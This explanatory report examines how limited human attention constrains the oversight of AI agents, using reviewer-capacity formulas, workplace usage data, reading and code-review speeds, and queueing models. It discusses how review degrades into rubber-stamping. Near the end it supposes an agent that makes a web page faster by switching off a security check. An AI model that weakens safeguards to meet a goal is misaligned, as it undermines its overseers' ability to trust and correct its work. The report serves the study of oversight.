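# Human attention as a limit on the oversight of AI systems

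## What overseers do and why their attention is limited

Human oversight of AI systems means checking what those systems do, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. Overseeing a chatbot takes little work, because a person asks a question, reads one answer and judges it. It takes more work to oversee an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without instruction at each step. One person can start several agents in a minute and then has to oversee all of them. That person, the overseer, can read, judge and remember only so much in a working day, however many agents are running.

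Software developers encountered this problem early. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who runs three separate sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, one for each job. One session builds a user-facing feature, another looks for a server-side bug, and the third writes tests. When the bug session stops to ask a question, the other two continue while the developer answers. Then the feature session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks the agent to add a dark theme. Depending on the settings, each agent may also present a plan before it starts and pause for an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action.

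Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who most commonly ran three sessions at once. All 14 described coordinating and monitoring the sessions as a real burden. One, who runs five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". These were heavy users inside Microsoft's research organisation, half of them doctoral interns, so they represent keen adopters rather than the average programmer.

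### Forms of oversight

Some overseers approve or reject single actions, such as running a command. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that designers fix in advance for specific kinds of action from reviews that the controlling software requests during a run because it has detected odd behaviour or rising costs. Even these yes-or-no decisions require a lot of context. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the overseer has to judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions. People who answer many such prompts also stop looking closely, which researchers call approval fatigue.

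Overseers who approve a plan are judging the work before there is any to inspect. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who drafted plans with their agents, broke large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to guide the agent. Some also set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. This early effort reduces the repairs needed later. Approving one plan can replace approving dozens of actions, but only if the agent follows the plan, and one developer described agents that made an important technical decision and hours later made a different one. Several of the developers nonetheless treated a good plan as evidence of good work.

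Watching an agent live takes steady attention through long stretches when nothing needs doing, and few people do it. Most of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked. They glanced at it, or noticed that a run was taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, and that explanation weakens as agents take on longer tasks.

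The duty these developers talked about most was reviewing finished work, which requires understanding something someone else made. "My understanding of it is very surface level," said one developer of agent-written code, who had to do a good deal of reading to make a change as small as a font size. Standards varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line destined for a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. When a developer sends code back for a fix, the agent may also change other parts, so the developer has to read all of it again.

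An overseer who cannot read everything can audit a sample. Each sampled item still takes as much reading, and the overseer must also judge what the sample implies about the rest. A random sample of 50 results from 1,000 will almost certainly include a fault that affects one result in ten, but it has only a 5% chance of including any particular bad result.

Unlike the overseer's other tasks, requests for help come at times set by the agent's progress. The overseer has to leave other work, reconstruct the problem and supply the missing fact or decision. The same is true of escalation, where software sends a case to a person instead of deciding it. Long and colleagues found that questions and errors needed an immediate response but were also the signals developers missed most consistently.

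### Memory, decisions, switching and awareness

Working memory, the small store that keeps information ready for use, limits all of these duties. The standard modern estimate of its capacity comes from Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), which reviewed many kinds of experiment and concluded that people hold about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. This is lower than the "seven, plus or minus two" that the psychologist George Miller made famous in 1956. A chunk is a group of items with strong links to one another and weak links to anything else in mind at the time. For example, Cowan's string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters but forms only four chunks for a reader who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Expertise therefore lets people hold more information in the same number of chunks. A developer who knows a program well can hold a whole module as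 one chunk. Code that an agent wrote may be harder to group this way, which may be part of why it feels so much harder to review.

The figure of four chunks appears when people are prevented from grouping or rehearsing items, and Cowan listed seven rival views, including the view that no general limit exists. In later experiments by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks. Capacity also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four to five for colours and only one to two for shaded cubes. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still dispute how to define and measure the limit. An agent is not a chunk, so the memory limit does not by itself explain why developers usually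 run three sessions. Screens and notes hold much of what a developer would otherwise have to remember, and fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, depends on much besides memory.

People also make hard decisions one at a time. When laboratory psychologists present two tasks in quick succession, each requiring a choice, people delay the second response, an effect called the "psychological refractory period". Some theorists attribute it to a bottleneck in the mind. Meyer and Kieras, whose rival account Cowan discusses, attribute apparent limits to the way people schedule tasks that they must do in order. The laboratory tasks are simple and the delays last fractions of a second, so they are little help in estimating how long an overseer needs to settle a design question. Under either theory, though, if two agents both need a difficult answer from the same overseer,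 one has to wait while the overseer deals with the other.

Switching between agents takes extra effort because the overseer must recall the background of each. A developer in the study by Long and colleagues concentrated on one window and then "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given in another. Seven of the 14 participants kept text files of decisions and outcomes, partly to help them recall this background faster. If each switch takes roughly the same effort, six short questions from six agents will tire a person more than six from one agent. The study did not time the switches, so its evidence of how much effort they take comes from what participants reported.

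The last limit concerns situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what comes next. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it declines as a person shifts from doing a task to receiving information about it. The developers with parallel sessions watched for a spinner to stop, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, but they still missed updates when they turned away.

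Better displays help with part of this, though they can show an agent's status more easily than whether its work is right. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting, and tried it with 16 developers. The developers reported less tracking and switching, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent.

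### The capacity inequality

These limits lead to a claim that an organisation could test. Oversight is adequate only if the checking required is no more than the number of reviewers multiplied by what each can check at the accuracy needed:

D ≤ N × R(q)

Here D is the number of items per hour that need a person's check, and N is the number of overseers on duty. R(q) is review capacity, the number of items one overseer can check in an hour at catch rate q, where the catch rate is the share of bad items that the overseer stops. The overseer must also keep false alarms, harmless items flagged as dangerous, to a level the organisation can tolerate. The inequality includes q because overseers could otherwise reach a very high review rate by approving items without reading them.

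Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same constraint in units of time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs submitted for review, L is the reviewer time each output requires, and C is the reviewer time available. If N overseers work T hours each, then C is N × T and each overseer can check T/L items, so dividing both sides by L gives the inequality above. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, compare the rate at which agents generate decisions with the rate at which a person can verify them. All three versions are arguments about capacity rather than measurements of it, and Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis.

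According to Naito, reviewers past this limit must either leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly, and both lower the probability d of detecting an error. If each of V outputs contains an error with probability p, reviewers miss V × p × (1 − d) errors, and the institution learns only of the V × p × d that they catch. For example, if 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, reviewers with a detection rate of 90% report 18 and miss 2. If the rate falls to 50%, they report 10 and miss 10, so anyone who judges quality by the number of reported errors would conclude that it had improved.

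Romanchuk and Bondar go further and hold that beyond some threshold, review stops working altogether and approval becomes a ritual. They derive the threshold from their assumptions and say that it needs no calibration, but a gradual decline would fit the same assumptions. Naito's only field evidence comes from patent offices. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. This supports a decline in the quality of review but does not show a threshold beyond which it stops working.

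A proper test would plant known faults in the stream of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. An organisation could first measure R(q) at a comfortable pace and then raise D. If the inequality holds, once D passes N × R(q), either the catch rate will fall below q or the queue will keep growing. If neither happens well past that point, either the claim or the measurement of R(q) is wrong. Measuring R beforehand is essential, because otherwise one could explain away any result by revising it.

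An overseer with ample time over a week may still have none in the minute when an agent is about to act. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore compares median review time with the decision window. If the window is shorter than a competent reviewer needs, the paper takes the action out of the review queue and places it under limits that people set in advance.

Growth in load makes the constraint harder to meet by hiring. Naito shows that if load grows at a compound annual rate g and capacity stays fixed at s times the initial load, load overtakes capacity after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. The result assumes that training and AI tools raise a reviewer's output only by a bounded factor. If capacity also compounded, load would overtake it only by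 growing faster.

Naito had in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. A company that runs its own agents controls the amount itself and can start fewer of them. One developer in the study by Long and colleagues used only one screen to limit the number of agents running.

### What more reviewer time would not cure

Satisfying the inequality does not guarantee good oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports the view of Sterz and colleagues that an overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of their own faculties (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Extra hours can relieve fatigue and allow more reading, but they give the overseer little expertise and no power to intervene.

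A simple trial can show whether an overseer missed a fault for lack of attention: the same overseer reviews the same item with no deadline and no other agents to watch. If the overseer now finds the fault, the problem was a lack of attention. Otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that a low unaided catch rate on planted faults indicates missing competence, and that gaps in the decision records indicate missing information. Expertise can also fade through long reliance on automation, so a reviewer who passed the trial last year may fail it now.

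Authority is another separate matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the power to stop or roll back an agent's actions as a separate control. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who used agents set up by another team and had no say in which model ran them. A person in that position may see a recurring fault clearly but be unable to remove its cause.

Overseers can also fail because of how they check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the fault. More hours of the same checks would not have helped, but time may still have played some part, since devising a diagnostic test takes longer than running a generic one.

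### The duty in the EU AI Act

European law will soon require much of this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in its current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

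The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Even then, it may not apply to many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so the duty would often not cover a developer's three coding sessions. Where Article 14 does apply, it requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" but sets no maximum number of cases per overseer, so providers and deployers have to work out that number themselves.

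## How much checking AI agents create

Setting a limit on cases per overseer requires an estimate of D, the number of items per hour that need a person's check. Most available figures instead measure a related quantity: the text agents produce, the decisions they hand to people, or the hours people spend supervising them. These quantities can move in opposite directions. If a developer lets an agent run commands without asking, the agent makes fewer requests and probably produces more text, while the hours of supervision depend on how much of that text the developer reads.

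### Text produced

AI companies count text in tokens, the fragments that a language model reads and writes one at a time. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three-quarters of a word in English.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, used tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. It first estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, one based on hardware and the other on usage. For the hardware estimate, it put OpenAI's capacity for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, or about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, it assumed 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day of 4,000 tokens each, added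 a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, and got 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

The second step was to convert tokens into workers. People think at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens correspond to about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, the researchers used software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million,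 and called the calculation speculative.

The number of tokens per task matters more for oversight than the number of workers. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words per minute, a person can read 20,000 tokens in an hour. Reading everything GPT-5 wrote during a one-hour task would therefore take between 5 and 50 hours, so a person who wanted to check all of it could do the task faster alone. This range is for one model in 2025, and later models may need more or fewer tokens for the same task.

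More recent numbers come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long each employee would need to read what their agents wrote in a week. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives these figures for four groups of staff. The last column here follows from the report's assumptions of 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute.

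| Team | Hours to read one week of output | Tokens per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 8.5 million |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers and researchers could not keep up even if they worked every hour of it. The calculation covers interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs, and excludes agents that run in the background.

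The amount of text an agent writes is still a poor guide to how much checking people need to do. Much of it is working material, such as plans, intermediate steps and code that the agent later replaces, and a reviewer may need only the final version. But a command only a few tokens long can need careful checking if it deletes a customer database. Token counts are also a poor measure of how much work an agent has done. At Epoch AI's rate, 8.5 million tokens would correspond to anything from 8.5 to 85 hours of a person's work, and the estimate is even less certain because the rate came from a different company's model. People also check text more slowly than they read it, since they have to work out whether it is right.

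### Decisions requested

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest data on how often agents stop for a person. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. The main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. For 74%, the developers relied mainly on human evaluation to judge whether the agent worked well, and supplemented it with methods such as having another model grade the output.

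Neither percentage measures the share of work that people check. The 68% is a share of systems, which varied widely in size. Some 43% of systems served hundreds of users a day, while 26% served from tens of thousands to more than a million, so a few large systems could take more steps than all the others combined. The 74% describes how teams evaluate their agents, and a team can rely entirely on human judgement while looking at a small sample of results. The interviews give a better idea of the daily work. Agents prepared insurance approvals for clinicians or helped engineers sort through incidents, and experts typically did the final review.

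The interviews also show that checking can arrive unevenly. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background while people did something else, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An overseer whose agents finish overnight may find several hundred results waiting at nine in the morning, so an hourly average of D would badly understate the morning's load.

Pan and colleagues recruited their participants largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. They ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Many teams had also deliberately limited their agents' autonomy, giving up some capability for control. As agents become more reliable, those teams have an obvious reason to raise the ten-step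 limit.

Usage data from Anthropic suggest that coding agents were already running for longer. According to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Claude completed at least 21 actions in a row without human input, compared with 10 six months earlier. Pinkston (2026) reports that the longest runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a more capable model can finish the same work sooner. Duration is also an imperfect measure of how much checking a run creates, since a 45-minute run might end in one short answer or in forty changed files.

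Longer runs mean fewer stops per action, but the total number of stops can still rise. Suppose an organisation's agents used to stop after every 10 actions and now stop after every 21, which roughly halves the stops per action. If the agents also carry out five times as many actions, staff will face about 2.4 times as many stops as before.

Agents make some decisions without sending a person a request. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Timewell's account of the study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and the agent made the rest. Some of the agent's choices, such as variable names, hardly matter, but others determine whether a program is secure. A count of requests omits all of these choices, though a careful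 reviewer would want to examine some of them afterwards.

Counting requests also treats them as equal. An engineer quoted in the report by Wilmers and colleagues compared agents to small children, who demand help as urgently when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding from a cut finger. The overseer has to spend attention working out which request matters more before solving either problem.

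The number of approval requests a person gets depends heavily on policy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic has argued against requiring a person to approve every action, saying this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would lose from such a rule, but the number of prompts supports its concern about friction. A single run of 21 actions would generate 21 approval prompts, most of them probably about harmless steps.

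### Hours spent minding agents

Two claims about hours circulated widely in 2026, and both measure something broader than checking.

The share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent managing and checking other agents rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to a report by Wilmers and colleagues, who call this activity "meta-work". They combined personnel records, usage logs, calendars and internal messages with interviews of 17 employees. Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary, that an automatic classifier went through 2,000 one-line summaries of employees' chats with Claude and picked out those about organising agents rather than doing the job itself. This covers writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting ways of working. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce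 Kit*, dates the rise to the period from autumn 2025 to spring 2026.

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the increase from 10% to 22%, even if only 200 summaries came from each end of the period. But a classifier given one line per chat could mislabel many chats, and employees may have changed how they describe their work over those months.

A greater difficulty is that the percentage is a share of sessions rather than working hours, and an employee may spend two minutes on one session and an afternoon on the next. It includes sessions spent building tools, which may reduce checking later. It probably also misses a lot of ordinary checking. If a developer asks Claude for a feature and then reads the code, the classifier would presumably count that session as the job itself, not as meta-work. The 22% is therefore better evidence that people are reorganising their work around agents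 than of how long they spend checking the agents' output. Employees also describe this reorganisation. In an April 2026 staff survey, one in five answers to an open question about daily work described a role "shifting from actually doing work to managing Claudes" (Token Runner, *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

Anthropic's researchers also found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 in the research organisation. Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of all agents and subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job), excluded any wait longer than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. One employee with ten subagents running for an hour would add ten agent hours, even if the subagents combined their results into a single page for that person to read. The ratio roughly indicates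 how many agents are running, but estimating how much checking they create also requires a figure for how often they need someone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that agents do a great deal of work, and it has not released the underlying data. It is also an unusual workplace. It has more than 3,500 employees, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and its staff feel pressure to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be a leading indicator for other employers. That seems plausible for software companies, but hospitals and courts would have stronger reasons to limit their use of agents.

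The second claim is that office workers spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting". It comes from a survey by the Work AI Institute at Glean, a company that sells workplace AI tools. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) describes a sample of 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, with 3,000 in the United States and 1,500 each in Britain and Australia. They answered in December 2025 and January 2026. According to rawveg's *Botsitting*, workers first reported how much time AI saved them, then how much they spent giving it context, supervising its output, debugging its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards. Glean's release also lists switching between tools.

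Checking is therefore only part of the 6.4 hours of botsitting, and the published figures do not show how large a part. If it were half, an average worker would check for a little over three hours a week. The 6.4 hours made up 37% of the time respondents spent with AI, which implies about 17 hours a week with AI in total. People are also unreliable at recalling small pieces of time across a week, and few record how long they spend looking over an AI's answer.

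Glean has a commercial reason to emphasise lack of context, since it sells products that connect AI tools to a company's internal data. The survey's main conclusion is that a lack of context offsets the gains from AI, but the supporting figures are suggestive at best. Among workers whose AI tools lacked context, 35% cleaned up after AI at least weekly, compared with 24% of the others. Companies that connect their tools well may also train their staff better, which could explain some of the difference. Researchers at several universities worked on the survey with Glean, which lends it some credibility, but the result still depends on which activities were counted as botsitting.

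Glean also reports that 69% of AI users admitted to passing on AI-generated work that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind. Hours spent on checking therefore measure how much checking people did, which can be much less than the work needed. A team that stopped checking would record zero hours even if its agents still needed oversight.

Company software can also miss the time people spend checking. In an example from rawveg, a task that used to take 20 minutes now takes 5 minutes of generation and 15 minutes of checking and correction. The person saves no time, but a dashboard that records only the time spent in the AI tool shows the task finished in 5 minutes. An organisation that wants to measure checking time has to log it separately.

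Some academics object to treating these hours as waste. *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) describes a paper by Yogesh Dwivedi and colleagues in the *Journal of Computer Information Systems* that presents this work as the way AI output becomes reliable and suited to its setting. On that view, a rise in checking hours could mean that an organisation has started to take the work seriously.

Checking may also move from one person to another. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe offices where a colleague with AI produces a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and an expert spends hours correcting it. They say that writers used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and reviewers 20%, and that reviewers now do more than 80%. These percentages draw on an industry panel held for business students, and nobody measured them. If they are roughly right, a survey that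 averages over all employees will hide the problem, because a few experts do most of the checking while their colleagues save time.

### Code waiting for review

At Anthropic, commits per engineer (a commit is a saved set of changes to a program) reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The company's legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts per person, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. The need for checking probably rose just as unevenly.

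Anthropic was growing fast over the same months, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the agents. They tracked 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not, month by month, and found that output jumped after adoption. However, engineers chose when to start, and those facing a large, easily automated job had more reason to.

The fivefold rise in commits may overstate the growth in reviewing, because engineers can split the same work into smaller commits and one review may cover several of them. Dominguez trusts this number less than any other in the report. But if the typical change stayed the same size and still needed a human reader, each engineer would have had five times as much to review within a year, unless people read less of each change or software took over part of the job.

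Agent-written code did not seem to cause more trouble than handwritten code once it was in place. Wilmers and colleagues compared the two for the same engineer, month and part of the program, and found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed the code. But engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so these counts are limited evidence that an agent's change needs no more checking than a person's. The reported errors that Naito discusses have the same weakness.

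In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that this measure counts an employee's sleep as a bottleneck if the clock runs overnight. Hochstein points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and an employee may have good reason to leave one waiting.

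Waiting time does matter for estimates of demand, because slow answers delay the next request. If an agent waits four hours for every hour it works, instant replies could let it finish the same sessions in a fifth of the time and make up to five times as many requests per hour. The true multiple is surely lower, given Neely's objection. But an organisation that hires more overseers should expect some of the new capacity to be taken up by requests that delays had held back.

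### Estimating demand for one deployment

Company-wide averages cannot tell a particular team how much checking its agents will need. For that, the team has to know four things about its own deployment:

W = A × a × s × m / 60

The amount of checking depends on the number of agents running at once (A), the number of actions each takes per hour (a), the share of those actions that need a person (s), and the minutes a person needs for each case (m). The agents produce D = A × a × s cases per hour, so each hour of operation creates W = D × m / 60 hours of checking. For example, if 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour, 2% of the actions need a person, and each case takes three minutes, the agents produce 120 cases an hour, which take six hours to check. Six people could keep up only by working without a pause, which nobody does for long.

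The logs of most agent software should supply the first two variables, provided the team decides what counts as one action. If an agent edits ten files to make one correction, the team could count that as ten actions or as one. Either definition works if the team also uses it to estimate s and m. Subagents should count toward A only if they act independently, since otherwise the team will count the same work twice.

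The share that needs a person, s, is harder to establish. Logs record the escalation rate, which is the share of actions or results that software actually sends to a person. A manager can halve that rate by changing the permission settings, without changing how many actions need a check. To estimate s, the team can take a random sample of the actions that the software let through and ask an expert which ones a person should have seen. If the software escalates 1% of actions and the expert would have wanted to see another 1%, s is 2%, twice the escalation rate.

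Minutes per case should include the time to recall what the agent was doing, find the evidence and record a decision. An average can be misleading. If 95 cases take one minute each and five take 40 minutes each, the mean is just under three minutes, but the five long cases account for about two-thirds of the work. Teams that time only the simple approvals will miss most of the work.

Rejected work adds to the number of checks when the agent tries again. If reviewers reject a fraction r of everything they check, including repeat attempts, the number of checks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). With r at 20%, 100 original cases require 125 checks. Checking time grows by the same factor if a corrected item takes as long to check as a new one, which fits what developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about having to reread all the code after a fix.

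Because the variables multiply, modest uncertainty in each produces a very wide range of estimates for checking time. In the example with 100 agents, a team might know A and a exactly but know only that s is between 0.5% and 5% and m is between one and five minutes. Checking would then take between half an hour and 25 hours for each hour of operation. An expert could narrow that range considerably by reviewing a few hundred sampled actions and timing the work, but another month of activity logs would not narrow it.

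## How much one person can check

The minutes an overseer spends on each case, m in the estimate above, depend on how closely they have to check it. Reading an item takes much less time than deciding whether it is right, and researchers have timed both.

### Reading speed

Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. Textbooks long gave 300 as the typical speed, based partly on ten MIT undergraduates, who probably read faster than most people.

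The participants were mostly university students reading in their own language. One study also tested people from outside the university, who read 218 words per minute, compared with 248 for the students. Most tests lasted a minute or two. People did not read more slowly in longer tests, but even in the longest study they read for only 80 minutes per condition, so a figure for an eight-hour day is an extrapolation.

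Brysbaert excluded proofreading and studying for facts, which are closer to what an overseer does. In some older tests, students read short paragraphs and marked the one word that spoiled the sense of each. They covered about 309 words per minute with primary-school text. With harder text, students managed 212 on one test, and 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978 on another. The tests also differed in length, but it seems that looking for an error in difficult text can halve a person's reading speed.

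### Inspection speed

Software engineers have better data on judging, because some of them record how many lines they review and how many defects they find. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who had followed the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people log their time and every defect. Developers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of its defects. Review speed affected the result even after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability.

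Reviewing code at 200 lines an hour, or a little over three lines a minute, is slow because the developer goes through the program repeatedly. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, describe a procedure in which the developer takes one item from a checklist of common mistakes, searches the whole program for only that mistake, and then starts again with the next item. They recommend this because people reading informally tend to see what they expect to see. They also advise reviewing at most 200 to 300 lines at a time to keep the job manageable. With this method, developers in their data found only 62% of the defects they had introduced while coding.

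In both studies, people reviewed their own small programs, mostly in or around a course. An overseer who did not write the code has to understand it first, and may well need longer.

In a study of everyday work at the network equipment company Cisco, 50 developers carried out 2,500 code reviews covering 3.2 million lines over ten months. According to an account in CMCrossroads, they found fewer defects per line when they went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and a reviewer going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. The account recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the blogger Conley's summary of the full study, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found a below-average density of defects in 87% of cases.

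Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, ran this study. The study's measure is flawed because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Clean, simple code takes less time to read and has fewer faults, so fast reviews would find fewer defects even if speed did no harm. Data from the Personal Software Process come closer to measuring a catch rate because developers also logged the defects that surfaced later in testing. The findings from the two sources still agree, and a limit between 200 and 400 lines an hour is a reasonable starting point for R(q) in code review. Few people seem to observe this limit. The average Cisco review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times Smart Bear's recommended maximum, though a few very large changes may account for much of that average.

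If we guess that a line of code averages roughly ten tokens, a person inspecting 200 lines an hour covers 2,000 tokens. Someone who only reads, at 240 words per minute, covers about 19,000 tokens an hour. Judging code may therefore take around ten times as long as reading.

Naito divides the time per item into three parts, which helps to explain the gap. The reviewer first works out what kind of statement the item makes, since facts, inferences and calculations need different tests. The reviewer then applies the test, and finally acts on the result, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that more accurate AI systems tend to shorten only the second part, partly because reviewers check less when they rarely find errors. The first and third parts remain, and the third grows as reviewers accept more items that they have to act on.

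### Readers per agent

A person who reads 240 words per minute for eight hours gets through 115,200 words, or about 150,000 tokens. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) gives nearly the same rate, 5.28 tokens per second. Based on the figures for GPT-5 in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an agent produces 0.8 to 8 million tokens when it does a full day of human work. Just reading that output would take about 5 to 50 people a full working day.

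This is an upper bound for most oversight, since much of the text is repetitive working material. OpenAI explains on its help pages that generated tokens can include internal reasoning that does not appear in the answer, so some of the text never reaches a reader.

An overseer can also check many results without knowing how the agent reached them. If an agent spends three hours trying to speed up a web page, a developer can load the page and see whether it is now fast. This works only for the property the developer tests. The page may load quickly because the agent switched off a security check, which the developer would discover only by reading the changes. If the overseer is concerned with how the agent behaved, such as whether it opened files it should not have opened, the overseer needs to inspect the record of its actions.

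*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also proposes a lower bound, which is that a person must inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output to check it meaningfully. The fraction depends on how far the person trusts the agent. Trust could in principle reduce it almost to zero, but the person can only learn from experience how much trust is justified, and the experience needed grows with the size of the work. The paper assumes this fraction rather than measuring it. Its size matters a great deal, because if an overseer had to read 2% of what the agent wrote, the work of 5 to 50 readers would shrink to between 50 minutes and a little over one working day for each day of the agent's work.

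### Why cases wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why an overseer with enough time to do all the checks can still keep agents waiting for a long time.

Suppose cases arrive at a rate of λ per hour and a reviewer who works without a break can finish μ per hour. Utilisation, the fraction of working time the reviewer spends actively handling cases, is arrivals divided by service capacity:

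ρ = λ / μ

If ρ is 1 or more, cases arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can finish them, and with random arrivals the queue grows without limit. If ρ is below 1, the reviewer keeps up on average, but cases still wait because they sometimes arrive close together, and the reviewer cannot use an earlier quiet period to check them in advance.

The simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and independently, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, in which short cases are common and long ones rare. With this distribution, the time a case still needs does not depend on how long the reviewer has already spent on it. A new case therefore finds L cases ahead of it on average, each needing another 1/μ hours, and then takes 1/μ hours itself. Its mean time in the system is

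T = (L + 1) / μ

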